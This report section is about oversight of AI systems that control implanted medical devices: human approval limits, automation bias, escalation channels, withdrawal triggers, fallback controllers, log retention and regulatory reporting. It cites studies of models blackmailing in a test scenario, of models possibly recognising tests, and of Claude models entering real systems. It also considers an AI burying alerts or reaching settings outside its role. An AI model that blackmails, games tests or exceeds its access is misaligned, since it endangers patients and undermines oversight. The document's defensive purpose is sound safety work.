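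Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

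The reason for the low estimate matters more to a device designer than the estimate itself. An AI that has permission to set insulin doses needs no unusual capability to set a harmful one. Reassurance based on limited capabilities also weakens as models improve during the life of an implant. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the risk is hard to bound confidently, even over months. Companies publish alignment test results, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

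Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Testing the AI is still worthwhile because it can keep the worst models away from patients, and a better model will trigger the safeguards less often. But a test result applies to one model in one set-up, and the operator can replace that model the next day.

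### Can a person approve or override the AI?

Human approval works as a safeguard only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

A pacemaker can deliver about 100,000 pulses a day, and a patient who depends on them may faint within about ten seconds if they stop. Nobody can approve each pulse or step in quickly enough. An insulin pump allows more time, with one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Approving them all at 30 seconds each would take 2.4 hours a day, and 96 of the requests would arrive during eight hours of sleep.

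Overriding a decision afterwards is not much easier. If glucose is at 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it reaches 70 in 20 minutes, and a sleeping wearer may not wake in time. But a request to raise the maximum dose or change a brain stimulator's settings can usually wait a day or more. Human approval therefore suits these slow, lasting changes, while the device has to handle the fast ones by itself.

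Even with enough time, people tend to accept what a computer suggests, a habit known as automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Choosing among several categories is harder than approving or rejecting a setting, so the figures may not carry over exactly. Still, a clinic that relies on experts to catch bad settings should expect them to miss many. One inexpensive remedy is to have clinicians record their own choice before they see the AI's.

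Frequent alarms also make people less attentive. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded over 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. A managing AI that can send alerts could hide an important one among many unimportant ones, so a switch to the fallback controller should trigger a distinct sound that the AI cannot produce.

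An override also requires someone who can still do the work without the AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths called adenomas. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

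Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. When Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator, their hand-flying was mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next without automation. If clinicians are similar, rehearsals should have them choose a patient's settings unaided as well as practise switching the AI off.

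### A guaranteed pause and an independent review

The AI can also request a review itself. In *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Francesca Gomez borrowed methods that organisations use to stop stressed employees from doing harm. Gomez tested 10 models on the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's 2025 misalignment study, collecting 66,600 samples in total. Without added controls, the models blackmailed in 38.73% of samples on average. Giving them an escalation channel that was run from outside the company's management and guaranteed a pause and an independent review reduced the rate to 1.21%. Also sending them a compliance bulletin by email reduced it to 0.85%.

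That is a very large effect for such a simple measure, and a hospital could offer a managing AI the same kind of channel. During the pause, the device would have to switch to its fallback controller, since a pacemaker patient can't wait for a reviewer. The reviewer would need to be independent of the operator and have access to the device's own measurements, because the AI's account of the problem may be wrong.

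However, the study covers only one text-based scenario, and 1.21% is still about one sample in 83. The channel gives a model with conflicting goals a safe alternative, but it doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong, because that model has no reason to use it. A hostile operator could also disconnect the channel.

### When to withdraw the AI

Existing guidance covers the end of an AI system's service poorly. Chase and colleagues found that none of their interviews dealt with it and that commonly used descriptions of the AI lifecycle barely mention it. A hospital or manufacturer therefore has to write its own plan, starting with the signs that should prompt a withdrawal:

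- more switches to the fallback controller, or more commands at the limit, than usual
- the same unexpected change in many patients at once
- a difference between the AI's reports and the device's own records
- attempts to reach settings, servers or logs outside the AI's role
- a change of model or supplier that nobody announced.

An attempt by the AI to reach logs or settings outside its role justifies withdrawing it immediately. Switches justify withdrawal only above some threshold. If a pump wearer normally has two false switches a week, at random times, seven or more in one week would happen by chance about 0.45% of the time. Among 10,000 wearers, about 45 would reach that number in an ordinary week, so one wearer reaching it would be a poor reason to withdraw the AI from all of them.

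The total across all the pumps is much steadier. It would average 20,000 a week and typically vary by only about 141, so an increase of 600, or 3%, would almost certainly not be due to chance. The cause might still be harmless, such as a public holiday with large meals. Someone independent of the operator should do the counting, using data that comes directly from the pumps.

### Returning to manual or fixed control

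The order of the steps is important, because a device that loses its managing AI before its fallback controller is running may stop treatment.

1. Switch the device to the fallback controller and confirm that treatment continues.
2. Revoke the AI's permission to send commands, including through any backup account.
3. Copy the logs before anyone restarts, resets or updates the system.
4. Compare every setting in the device with the clinic's own record, since the AI may have changed some of them.
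5. Have a clinician choose the treatment until an independent review is complete.

Industrial guidance needs some adaptation for withdrawing control from an AI. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives three examples of what a control system might do when it loses processing or communication: alert the operator and then either do nothing else, shut down safely, or keep the last setting. Keeping the last setting is reasonable after a cable breaks but could be dangerous after a withdrawal, because the AI under suspicion may have chosen that setting.

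Manual control has worked in at least one serious attack. In December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and used the companies' own control systems to cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. This was possible because the equipment still had manual switches and staff knew how to use them.

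Hospitals already face a milder version of this problem when they lose access to their electronic records. A US government guide on contingency planning, part of the SAFER series, recommends keeping enough paper forms to run a ward for at least eight hours and holding an unannounced drill at least once a year. Written procedures are not enough without drills. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2018) examined 76 patient safety reports linked to these outages, and in 46% of them staff had not followed the procedures or had none to follow.

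Hospitals could also be without an AI for far longer than eight hours, and many could lose it at once. Chase and colleagues cite a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, which disrupted cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. A hospital may plan to send its patients to another hospital, but that plan fails if both use the same AI.

### Keeping the evidence

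A first search of the logs can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found only three of the four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts the scan had overlooked, which staff noticed in August while preparing records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

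If Anthropic had deleted its records after six months, it could not have found the January incident. An outside investigator's interest in the files also helped. Harm to a patient may go unnoticed for years, so a manufacturer should keep device logs for the life of the implant, including a copy that neither the managing AI nor the operator can alter.

### Telling regulators and patients

In the United States, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk generally has ten working days to report the correction or removal. Hospitals must report a device-related death within ten working days. In the European Union, the limit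 is 15 days for a serious incident, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health.

These deadlines start only when the company or hospital learns of the event, and a hostile operator may not tell them. Doctors and patients can report to the FDA themselves, but only if they know something has happened. Their first sign may be the alert the device gives when it switches to the fallback controller.

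The clinic should contact patients by telephone or letter, because the operator may control the app that normally delivers messages. Patients need to know what has changed, which symptoms to watch for and whom to call. For example, a patient whose insulin pump now gives only a background dose needs instructions for taking insulin with meals.
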